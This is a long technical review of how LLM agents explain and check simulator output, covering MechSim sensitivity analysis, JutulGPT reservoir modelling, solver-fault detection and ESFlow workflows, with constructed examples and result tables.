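- supporting evidence from the papers
- three to five claims, each tied to an assumption, a path and a piece of evidence

A verification agent makes three checks. The structural check looks for variables or arrows that don't belong in the simulator, such as an arrow from dead to susceptible. The evidence check tests whether each claim follows a valid path and has support. The empirical support check tests whether the recommendations agree with the simulator's output. If a check fails, the model rewrites the explanation.

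### The sensitivity formula

MechSim measures the effect of a parameter or assumption φ on an outcome y as

E[y | do(φ = φ₂)] − E[y | do(φ = φ₁)].

E is the average over runs, which matters when the simulator includes randomness. The "do" means the software sets φ to a value and leaves everything else alone. Without it, the formula would compare runs that happened to have different values of φ and might also differ in other ways.

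For the peak infection rate in a COVID-19 scenario, MechSim's largest score is 5.57, for R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The contact rate is second, at 2.35. In a standard epidemic model, 10% more contacts raise R₀ by 10%, so equal percentage changes in the two should have the same effect. The gap between the scores probably reflects how much the software changed each parameter, and the published scores don't include those settings. An agent might therefore be wrong to conclude from the scores that R₀ matters more than twice as much as contacts.

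The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. Letting immunity wane after 180 days instead of lasting permanently raises the peak by 22.3% and deaths by 15,240. Making severe cases dominant raises the peak by only 8.1% but deaths by 31,100. An agent that names "the main driver" therefore has to specify which outcome it is explaining.

### A school closure under two contact assumptions

The following constructed example shows how much a causal claim can depend on one assumption. In a town of 10,000 people, a disease has an R₀ of 2, and a quarter of all contacts take place at school. In the simplest epidemic model, the largest share of people infectious at the same time is

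1 − (1 + ln R)/R,

where R is the average number of people each case infects at the start, and R is above 1. With the schools open, R is 2 and the peak is 15.3% of the town. If closing the schools removes a quarter of all contacts, R falls to 1.5 and the peak to 6.3%. If the children meet just as many people elsewhere, R stays at 2.

| Contact assumption | Peak, schools open | Peak, schools closed | Effect of closing |
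|---|---|---|---|
| School contacts disappear | 1,534 | 630 | −904 |
| Children meet elsewhere instead | 1,534 | 1,534 | 0 |

An agent that uses the first model can correctly report that closing the schools lowers the simulated peak by 904 people. But the modeller had assumed that closing schools reduces contacts, so the re-run isn't evidence for it. In MechSim's main published example, the model halves everyone's contacts when schools close and people work from home. The explanation includes a caveat about this assumption, which refers to research that found a 20 to 40% reduction in transmission during school holidays.

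### What one changed input can show

If changing a single input alters the result, that input has an effect, "at least at that location in input space", as *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) puts it. The effect may differ at other input values. If R₀ were 0.9, for example, there would be no epidemic in the town and closing the schools would achieve nothing.

The main weakness of changing one input at a time is that it misses joint effects, as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out. Suppose the town's hospitals overflow when more than 500 people are infectious, and that working from home would also remove a quarter of all contacts. Either measure alone lowers the peak to 630, so the hospitals still overflow. With both, R is 1 and the outbreak never grows. An agent that tested each measure separately would report that neither prevents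 the overflow, and a reader might wrongly conclude that combining them wouldn't either. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a similar case, in which two parameters have minor effects separately and a strong effect together.

The result also depends on the starting point. If both measures are already in force, lifting either one causes an overflow, so each now looks decisive even though neither is the sole cause of the hospitals coping. Credit scores depend on their baselines in the same way.

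Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten measures that can each be on or off already give 1,024 combinations. Global sensitivity analysis instead samples many inputs at once across their whole range and estimates how much of the variation in the output comes from each input and from their interactions. Changing one input at a time covers only a cross-shaped part of that range, and according to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), the fraction explored shrinks very fast as the number of parameters grows.

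Neither method shows that the effect exists outside the model. The MechSim paper compared six COVID-19 simulators with held-out US data. All six had larger errors, on each of the three measures reported, than ARIMA, a statistical method that extrapolates past values without modeling any disease mechanism. A simulator can forecast badly and still get the direction of a policy's effect right, but re-running it can't establish that it does.

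### What still depends on the language model

Only the re-runs give MechSim evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's interpretation. A language model extracts the graph, and the verification agent, also a prompted language model, compares the explanation with that graph. If the extraction is wrong, the check can reject a true explanation or accept a false one.

The published graph for the SEIR-HD simulator illustrates the risk. The list of simulators describes SEIR-HD as treating deaths in the community separately from deaths in hospital. But the graph has no arrow from infectious to dead, so in the graph people can die only after entering hospital. If the list is right, the structural check would reject a claim that some people die outside hospital, even though the simulator includes such deaths.

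MechSim also does its re-runs before the model writes the explanation. Its prompts give the writer the top-ranked drivers and later have the verifier check whether the explanation reflects them. The prompts include no step for testing each finished claim with a new run, so a cause that the model adds while writing may never be tested.

MechSim's sample explanation, which the developers present as representative, contains several errors that such a step might have caught. It compares three simulators for a population of 500,000 with an R₀ of 2.8, and gives a peak of about 180,000 infections for SIR, the simplest of them. With a constant transmission rate, the formula above gives a peak of about 138,000 without the policy and 23,000 when contacts are halved, so either the run used other settings or the 180,000 figure didn't come from the run. The explanation also attributes 11,200 deaths to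 SIR, which doesn't model deaths. And it describes SIR's peak as 13% above the 155,000 from a second simulator, but it is 16% above.

The most serious error is about why SEIR-HD projects that hospitals will be over capacity for 28 days despite the policy. According to the explanation, the policy doesn't change the hospitalisation rate, so severe adult cases "accumulate at baseline rates". But that rate applies to each infectious person, and fewer infections mean fewer admissions. Comparing runs with and without the policy would show this directly. SEIR-HD also has no age groups, so no run of it could support a claim about adults.

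### Results in three settings

The developers tested MechSim on simulations of COVID-19, supply chains and measles, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B as the language models. They compared it with three other methods that received the same simulator output. Causal-Copilot searches the output data for causal structure, Logic-LM translates the results into logical rules that a program checks, and Graph of Thoughts generates several lines of reasoning and merges them.

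Language models scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on completeness, consistency with the mechanisms, scientific soundness and faithfulness to the output. MechSim ranked first or tied for first in 31 of 36 comparisons, but in only six of the nine on faithfulness, the criterion closest to grounding. Each cell below gives MechSim's faithfulness score, followed by the best score among the other methods.

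| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 3.4 / 3.4 | 4.2 / 4.6 | 3.2 / 3.8 |
| Supply chain | 4.6 / 3.2 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 3.8 / 3.6 |
| Measles | 4.6 / 4.4 | 4.0 / 3.2 | 4.4 / 4.8 |

The scoring probably favours MechSim. The prompt tells the judges which method produced each explanation and has them score its consistency with the extracted graphs, which MechSim's writer is instructed to follow step by step. No people rated the explanations, and Gurram's audit showed that LLM judges can be unreliable even with a neutral prompt.

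Removing the mechanism reasoning roughly halved the COVID-19 scores, and removing either the scenario analysis or the retrieved papers lowered them by about 18%. The developers don't report the effect of removing the verification step or the re-runs, so it isn't clear how much either contributes.

In a more objective test, each method recommended policies, and the developers compared these recommendations with a ranking from a more detailed simulator. For COVID-19, 82 to 83% of MechSim's top three choices were correct, against 67 to 80% for the best alternative. Random choice would score about 56%, since there were nine candidate policies and the reported precision and recall imply that five counted as correct.

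The supply-chain scores are higher, at 90 to 97%, but less informative because there were only six candidates. If five counted as correct, picking at random would score 83%. For measles with Claude, the paper's main table puts MechSim ahead of Logic-LM on recall among the top five, at 0.83 to 0.79, but the appendix table puts Logic-LM ahead, at 0.83 to 0.77.

### Agents that design their own experiments

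An agent can also choose the runs itself. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with the drug company AstraZeneca to help engineers design crystallisation processes. GPT-4o plans the experiments, changes one setting at a time, and compares each result with the baseline.

In one task, an engineer wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without the simulator, GPT-4o suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 to 3°C per hour to grow larger crystals. A single comparison in the simulator refuted this plausible causal claim, because the faster rate produced larger crystals.

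The system then recommended cooling even faster than 5.25. The quoted answer doesn't show that it had simulated a faster rate, and the crystals might stop growing or overshoot the target. The system also attributed the larger crystals to higher supersaturation, which promotes "faster nucleation and growth". Both supersaturation and crystal size rose with the cooling rate, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

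Two senior specialists rated the system's correctness at 4.1 out of 5 and its helpfulness at 4.2, averaged over five tasks. Its simulation calls were appropriate 94% of the time, but it made only 64% of the calls the reviewers considered necessary. The simulations confirmed 76% of its hypotheses, which is a measure of how well GPT-4o guesses. A refuted hypothesis is just as useful if the final answer reports it correctly.

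Xia and colleagues also count fewer hedging words as an improvement. The full system used 13.7 per 1,000 words, compared with 57.1 for GPT-4o alone. Their list of hedging words includes "if", "would" and "may", which an agent needs in order to say that it hasn't tested something. The recommendation to cool faster scores well on this measure partly because it omits these words.

*CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments inside a simulator more narrowly, to determine the direction of causal links. It learns a causal graph from simulations of social behaviour. When the records leave the direction of a link unclear, it changes one variable and observes whether the other responds.

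The same approach works for explanations of a language model's own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent edit prompts and measure the effect. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers found the agent's written explanations often compelling but thought many were probably partly wrong, so they used only the measured outcomes to decide whether a claim was true.

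They also set thresholds for claims that an edit changes the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by 15 or less, and they left out the cases in between. Simulators that include chance need a similar rule. If ten runs with schools open and ten with schools closed give slightly different average peaks, the agent should know beforehand how large a difference counts as an effect.

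### When a run takes hours

Most of MechSim's simulators are simple sets of equations that a computer solves quickly. But if each run took three hours, testing two alternative settings for each of ten parameters, plus a baseline, would take 21 runs, or 63 hours. If the simulator also included randomness and each setting needed 100 runs, the total would be about 260 days on one machine.

CovidSim, the Imperial College London model that informed UK policy in March 2020, has 940 inputs. Researchers who later studied its sensitivity narrowed these to 19 and still ran it 3,000 times for each scenario. Interactions between inputs accounted for at most 10 to 20% of the variation in deaths, so changing one input at a time would have missed relatively little in this case, but the researchers could only know that after the larger study. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19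 exit strategies* concludes that scaling up this kind of analysis takes a dedicated team as well as computing power.

Testing one claim takes far fewer simulator runs than ranking every parameter. The baseline run already exists, so testing a claim that the peak would be the same with schools open takes only one more run, or one more set of repeats. An agent could write its explanation first, list the causal claims in it, and test only those.

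*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) chooses claims in a similar way, though it checks facts and forecasts in general. The system writes five answers to a question, splits them into claims, and checks only uncertain claims that the simulator can test. A claim counts as uncertain if the answers give it little support. This saves effort, but a mistake that appears in all five answers looks certain and goes unchecked. GPT-4o's advice to cool more slowly could be such a mistake, since it follows a common rule of thumb.

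A surrogate is a fast approximation of the simulator, so each run takes less compute. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a family of sensitivity methods that work on surrogates. Xu and colleagues use a surrogate for climate questions because the full models would take too much compute. The results describe the surrogate, so an important claim is worth confirming with one run of the original simulator.

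Some simulators can also compute how fast the output changes with each parameter, without a separate run for each. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes this feature in Jutul, a simulator of underground reservoirs. Like OptiChat's dual values, these rates are reliable only for small changes. They can't show what would happen if a modeller replaced homogeneous mixing with a network of contacts.

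### Which of the six sentences a re-run would catch

A grid study usually takes seconds or minutes, so an agent would have time to re-run it to check the sentences about the rejected solar plant. Repeating the original study is enough to test sentences 1, 2 and 3, but sentences 4, 5 and 6 each need a different run.

| Sentence | Run that would test it | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct account | The same study again | Confirms it |
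| 2. 112% instead of 118% | The same study again | Contradicts it, though comparing it with the report is cheaper |
| 3. Wrong line | The same study again | Contradicts it, because line 13–15 is out of service |
| 4. Unsupported cause | The outage test with another route to the city | Contradicts it if the overload remains |
| 5. "A 40 MW plant would be approved" | The full study at 40 MW | Settles it within the model |
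| 6. "No stability problem was found" | A stability study | Replaces it with a result |

This method suits sentence 5 best because the sentence states an input and an outcome, as OptiChat's what-if questions do. For sentence 6, repeating the original study would seem to confirm the claim without actually doing so.

Sentence 4 is harder to test because someone first has to decide which bus represents the city and what counts as a "short route". If a language model decides, it may test a different claim from the one the reader understood. If adding a line to the city in the simulator removes the overload, the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. A new line changes flows across the whole grid, so it could relieve line 12–14 even if little of the plant's power was going to the city.

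## JutulGPT: when a valid simulation answers the wrong question

If an engineer sets up a simulation wrongly, re-running it repeats the mistake. An explanation of the output can then match it in every detail and still mislead. JutulGPT, an agent that simulates underground reservoirs, shows how this happens. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF released it in early 2026.

### Convergence, verification and validation

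Most simulators solve their equations approximately. A solver that repeatedly improves its answer has converged when the remaining error in the equations falls below a set tolerance. In a related sense, a calculation that advances through time converges if its result approaches a single value as the time steps get shorter.

Verification means checking whether the software solves the intended equations correctly, while validation means checking whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. AIAA's *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998) stresses that verification involves no claim about the real world. A tutorial by the NPARC Alliance, which NASA hosts, also separates verifying a code, which means finding its errors, from verifying a calculation, which means estimating how accurate one result is.

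A constructed example shows how a calculation can converge and still be wrong. A cup of coffee at 90°C stands in a room at 20°C and cools according to

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 20),

where T is its temperature and t is the time in minutes. After ten minutes it should be at 20 + 70e⁻¹ ≈ 45.8°C. Suppose the programmer forgets the room and writes dT/dt = −0.1T. With steps of 60, 30 and 6 seconds, the simplest method gives 31.4, 32.3 and 32.9°C. The results converge to 33.1°C, which is colder than the coffee would really be by almost 13 degrees.

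Verification would catch this error, for instance by comparing the result with the exact formula. If the programmer writes the equation correctly but the real cup has a lid, the calculation passes verification and fails validation, because the coffee cools more slowly than calculated.

### How JutulGPT builds a model

JutulGPT works with JutulDarcy, a program that simulates how fluids such as water and oil flow through porous rock. Users describe a reservoir in ordinary language, and a language model (GPT-5.2 in the published experiments) writes a script for the simulator. The model first looks for choices the user left open. Depending on how much autonomy it has, it either makes those choices itself and logs its assumptions, or asks the user.

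The agent then searches the simulator's documentation and example scripts, writes a script, and uses a static checker to look for errors before running it. It reads any error messages and solver diagnostics from the run. If something fails, it revises the script and tries again. It stops when the simulation completes and no identified ambiguity remains.

In one test, the developers asked for two simulations of water pushing oil from one corner of a square to the opposite corner, one with a favourable displacement, in which the water advances evenly, and one with an unfavourable displacement, in which it rushes ahead. The agent's script passed the static checker, but JutulDarcy returned an error because a function had received its arguments in the wrong form. The agent read the error and corrected the call, and the script ran in 33 seconds.

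The agent's planning notes, printed in the log in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, also contain a mistake that no error message would have revealed. A displacement is favourable when the water flows less easily than the oil, so the water should be more viscous, but the notes reverse this. The mistake apparently did no harm, because the script the agent then wrote makes water five times as viscous as oil by default, and its later explanation gives the correct rule. But if the agent had swapped the labels on the two runs, both would still have completed.

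### The question the agent didn't ask

A harder test involved a dome-shaped reservoir with 300,000 cells, three rock layers, four wells injecting water and three producing oil. The user told the agent to ask about important decisions and to state all its assumptions.

The agent asked about the rock's porosity, the fluids' viscosities and densities, the starting conditions, the wells and the shape of the dome. It proposed a value for each and gave a reason. The user accepted most of them but replaced the constant porosity with one that varied randomly. This approach helps someone who isn't sure what a simulator needs.

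However, the agent never asked how the densities change with pressure. It called a JutulDarcy function that treats the fluids as compressible by default. Neither the user nor the agent had made that choice, so it didn't appear in the log of assumptions. *Talking to your simulator* (Lie, Torben and colleagues, 2026), the developers' account of the project, calls this the tacit-assumption gap. In the simpler test, the agent had set the compressibility of both fluids explicitly, so it could make this choice but didn't do so consistently.

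Lie and colleagues expect better agents to make fewer explicit mistakes but not automatically fewer tacit ones. They want simulators to log their defaults, and they propose a checklist of the choices that each set-up leaves to a default. Both ideas seem sound, but logging is more reliable because it doesn't require the agent to notice that a choice exists.

### Three attempts to rebuild the model

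The developers then asked the agent to describe the finished reservoir model in three texts: detailed instructions for reproducing it, a technical report with equations, and a short journal-style summary. They gave each text to a fresh agent that had no access to the original code. All three agents produced simulations that ran to completion.

| Text | Fluids in the rebuilt model | Other differences from the original |
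|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | Compressible, as in the original | Random rock properties |
| Technical report | Incompressible | Random rock properties, solver settings |
| Journal-style summary | Incompressible | Random rock properties, solver settings, positions of the producing wells, shape of the dome, amount of water injected |

The rock properties differed even though the detailed instructions gave the same random seed, which makes a random-number generator repeat its sequence. The original script drew all the permeabilities for a layer and then all the porosities, while the rebuilt one alternated between them cell by cell, so the same sequence produced different values.

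Compressibility had a larger effect. In the original model, reservoir pressure brings the oil's density closer to the water's, and the two fluids form a mixed pattern. In the version rebuilt from the technical report, the water sinks quickly and runs along the bottom layer, where the rock is most permeable. An engineer might well place wells differently based on the second result.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the paper shows it in images and doesn't report how much oil each version produced. The two versions also had different random rock properties, although the developers expect those differences to average out. They point out that changing two lines of code would restore the original behaviour, but they don't report a run with only that change. With one attempt per text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from chance.

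Lie and colleagues say that none of the three texts mentioned compressibility, but the summary printed in the paper addresses it indirectly by stating that the flow "uses constant densities" of 1,000 and 800 kilograms per cubic metre. In the original model, densities changed with pressure. The agent that rebuilt the model followed the summary, and the mistake was in the first agent's description. Checking the figures would miss it, because the two numbers are presumably the correct surface densities and only the word "constant" is wrong.

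People have the same difficulty. In a benchmark for underground carbon dioxide storage, 18 teams simulated a problem that the organisers had specified in unusual detail. According to *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, set-up choices that the teams didn't report affected the results at least as much as the computational choices they documented.

### What a completed run proves

The paper calls a completed JutulDarcy run a certificate of physical validity, because the simulator finishes only if its equations have converged and the mass of each fluid balances within set tolerances. This is much better evidence than the absence of a crash. But unlike the Farkas weights for an infeasible problem, a completed run is convincing only if the solver's code is correct.

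It also can't show that the simulation is the one the user wanted. The original reservoir and all three rebuilt versions met the same standard, although their physics differed. Lie and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can converge and "still answer the wrong question".

JutulGPT's developers report case studies but no success rates. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with MOOSE, another simulation program. A MOOSE input file lists objects that each add a known term to the equations, so ordinary software can work out which equations a file represents. The researchers compared these with the intended equations for 220 requests.

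When three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, repaired their files using error messages, the final file ran in 39 to 40% of cases but had equations or conditions that differed substantially from the intended ones. When the models received a list of mismatches in the equations instead, this happened in 28 to 31% of cases.

A file counted as "ran" if the solver started before the first error, so some of these runs might have failed later. The list of mismatches came from comparing each file with the model's own reading of the request. If the model had misunderstood the request, a file based on that misreading would have shown no mismatch. This kind of comparison is still valuable because it checks what the simulator will solve before anyone looks at the results.

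### Can a language model recognise a faulty solver?

The solver itself can also be faulty. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) collected 32 short programs that solve standard equations for heat, waves and fluids. For each one, it added a faulty copy that still ran but contained small defects, such as a reversed sign or an extra term. Variants with missing comments, misleading comments or meaningless variable names brought the test to 128 sound and 128 faulty programs.

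Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified version or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict. Gemini 3.7 on its high thinking setting was right 93% of the time from reading alone. Running code added 1.9 percentage points to that, and 9.3 points to the lower starting score of Gemini 2.5 without thinking.

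With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 correctly rejected 121 of the 128 faulty programs. But it accepted only a quarter of the sound programs when the comments came from an unrelated solver, so its detection rate overstates how well it can tell faulty programs from sound ones.

Berman and colleagues also used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade the models' justification for every correct "faulty" verdict. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 identified none of the real defects in 31% of its justifications and made a false claim about the code in 21%. In one case with thinking off, it noticed that the output had become invalid but blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed. That calculation was correct, and the real defect was a reversed sign elsewhere.

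Gemini 3.7 did much better. It named at least one real defect every time, and 3 to 5% of its justifications contained a false claim about the code.

To test the grader, an expert independently assessed 20 randomly chosen justifications, ten from each Gemini version. The expert and the grader agreed on whether the justification named none, some or all of the defects in 18 cases, and on whether it made a false claim in 18 cases. In both disagreements about false claims, only the grader found a false claim, and the justification came from Gemini 2.5, so the 21% may be slightly too high. Because the audit used only one expert and 20 cases, it supports the general pattern better than the exact percentages.

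Running the code can also give false reassurance. In one episode, Gemini 3.7 examined a wave solver that contained an extra force. It compared the solver's saved output with the values it expected, found that they agreed, and declared the solver valid. But its diagnostic tested behaviour that already included the extra force, so the agreement didn't show that the solver was correct.

In a separate test, eight open-weight models looked for disagreements between a program, its output, its equations and a description. They reported one in 63% of cases where the program was faulty, but also in 47% of cases where everything agreed. A warning from one of these models would therefore be weak evidence of a fault. The programs averaged only 58 lines, and a production simulator would be much harder to review.

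### Letting the model assemble validated modules

Developers can avoid many of these errors by not letting the language model write the calculation. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) presents ESFlow, a system built on this principle that analyses climate model output, for example by comparing simulated and measured river flow. Experts wrote 24 tools for steps such as extracting data or computing an average. The language model chooses tools and connects them in a short workflow file, which ordinary software checks and runs.

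The researchers gave seven tasks to six language models, four times each. For comparison, the models also wrote complete Python scripts for the same tasks. A silent failure is a run that finishes and looks plausible but gives wrong numbers.

| Outcome of 168 runs | ESFlow | Free code | ESFlow after repair | Free code after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 9 | 143 | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 27 | 8 | 66 |
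| Obvious failure | 0 | 21 | 3 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 111 | 14 | 50 |

In the repair stage, a model whose run crashed received the error message and could try again up to three times. With free code, these retries turned 39 crashes into silent failures and only 6 into correct results. The three strongest models accounted for 26 of the 39 silent failures. An error message helps a model get past a crash, but averaging the wrong cells doesn't produce an error message.

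The comparison probably favours ESFlow. A run counted as correct only if its numbers exactly matched those from a workflow the researchers had built by hand, which is easier with the tools used in that workflow. The models also had to write each script without first inspecting the data, whereas a modern coding agent would inspect it. But many of the silent failures were real mistakes, such as converting the units of the simulated data but not the measurements.

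Different models often made the same mistake. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths the extremes away. Asking a second model to confirm the result would not reliably catch such an error.

All of ESFlow's silent failures came from one model, o4-mini, and most came from the same misreading. When asked for 1985–1989, the model entered the list "1985, 1989", so the tool averaged two years instead of five. The tool worked correctly on the wrong input, as the tools did in Gurram's wrong-argument test.

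This design makes ESFlow less flexible. It can't answer a question unless someone has written a tool for it, and its workflows can't include conditions such as "if the bias is large, check the rainfall". Zhou and colleagues report that some models still try to assemble an answer from the available tools when a request falls outside the tools' scope. Experts also have to maintain the tools, because a change in the climate model's output format could make an old tool return wrong numbers without raising an error. To handle JutulGPT's dome-shaped reservoir this way, someone would have had to write a tool for domes in advance.

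### Moving through recorded states

A design less restrictive than ESFlow's fixed workflows lets a language model choose each step but keeps a structured record of the current state. Millison, Sleeman and colleagues (2026), in *State Machine Structured Agents for Physical Science Reasoning*, built such an agent to study when Atlantic Ocean circulation might collapse. The software stores the goal, earlier results and errors in fixed fields, and it rejects simulator inputs outside their permitted ranges.

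The agent matched an oceanographer's systematic search on five of ten questions. It used 2 to 6 simulations per question, whereas the search used 11 to 38. In one case it tried a value below the permitted minimum, read the resulting error, and correctly based its answer on the earlier valid run.

But range limits didn't prevent wrong conclusions. For one parameter, the agent reported a value at which the circulation would shut off, but the search had found none. On another question, it said that increasing a parameter would change the circulation sooner, while the search found that decreasing it would. Its "no change" answers may also be wrong, because a few runs can easily miss a threshold. The language models in this test were small or old, so a current model might do better within the same structure.

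### What a report has to record

Suppose two engineers receive the same reservoir simulation and the same accurate summary of its output, but only one of them wanted compressible fluids. The summary answers only one engineer's question, but a program that compares only the summary with the output must give the same result for both, because its inputs are identical. Such a program also can't detect a faulty solver. "The coffee is at 33°C after ten minutes" matches the faulty solver's output, and the correct value of 45.8°C appears nowhere in the record.

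To find these errors, a reviewer needs to know how the run was produced. The table adds constructed entries to the report on the rejected solar plant.

| Field | Example entry | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their origin | Bus 14 and 50 MW from the user, line ratings from a 2024 grid file | A study of the wrong bus, or an outdated rating |
| Assumptions, including defaults | Plant at full output (chosen by the agent), emergency limit of 110% (default) | A scenario the user didn't mean |
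| Solver version | Version 2.3 | A defect that the developers discovered later |
| Tolerance and error reached | Allowed 0.01 MW, reached 0.002 MW | A result that the solver accepted too early |
| Checks not run | Stability, comparison with a second solver | A missing study that a reader takes for a pass |

Even with the correct account of the plant, the grid file's date is the only clue that the owner may have installed heavier cable since then.

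The software should fill in these fields, because a model can log only the choices it detects. ESFlow does part of this by saving the workflow with the exact version of its tools. Anyone who opened o4-mini's file could see that it listed two years. For JutulGPT, the report would need to list every setting the simulator used and mark those that neither the user nor the agent chose. That list could be long, so the settings that affect the result most should come first. Re-running the simulator with different values, as MechSim does, could identify those settings.

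Such a record helps a reviewer find a wrong set-up, but it can't show that the solver is correct or that the model suits its purpose. In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) distinguishes an assessment of what a model can do from an assessment of its results, and requires teams to track known defects. An agent's report could link to these assessments and defect records if they exist. If nobody has compared the simulator with measurements, the report should list that comparison under "checks not run".
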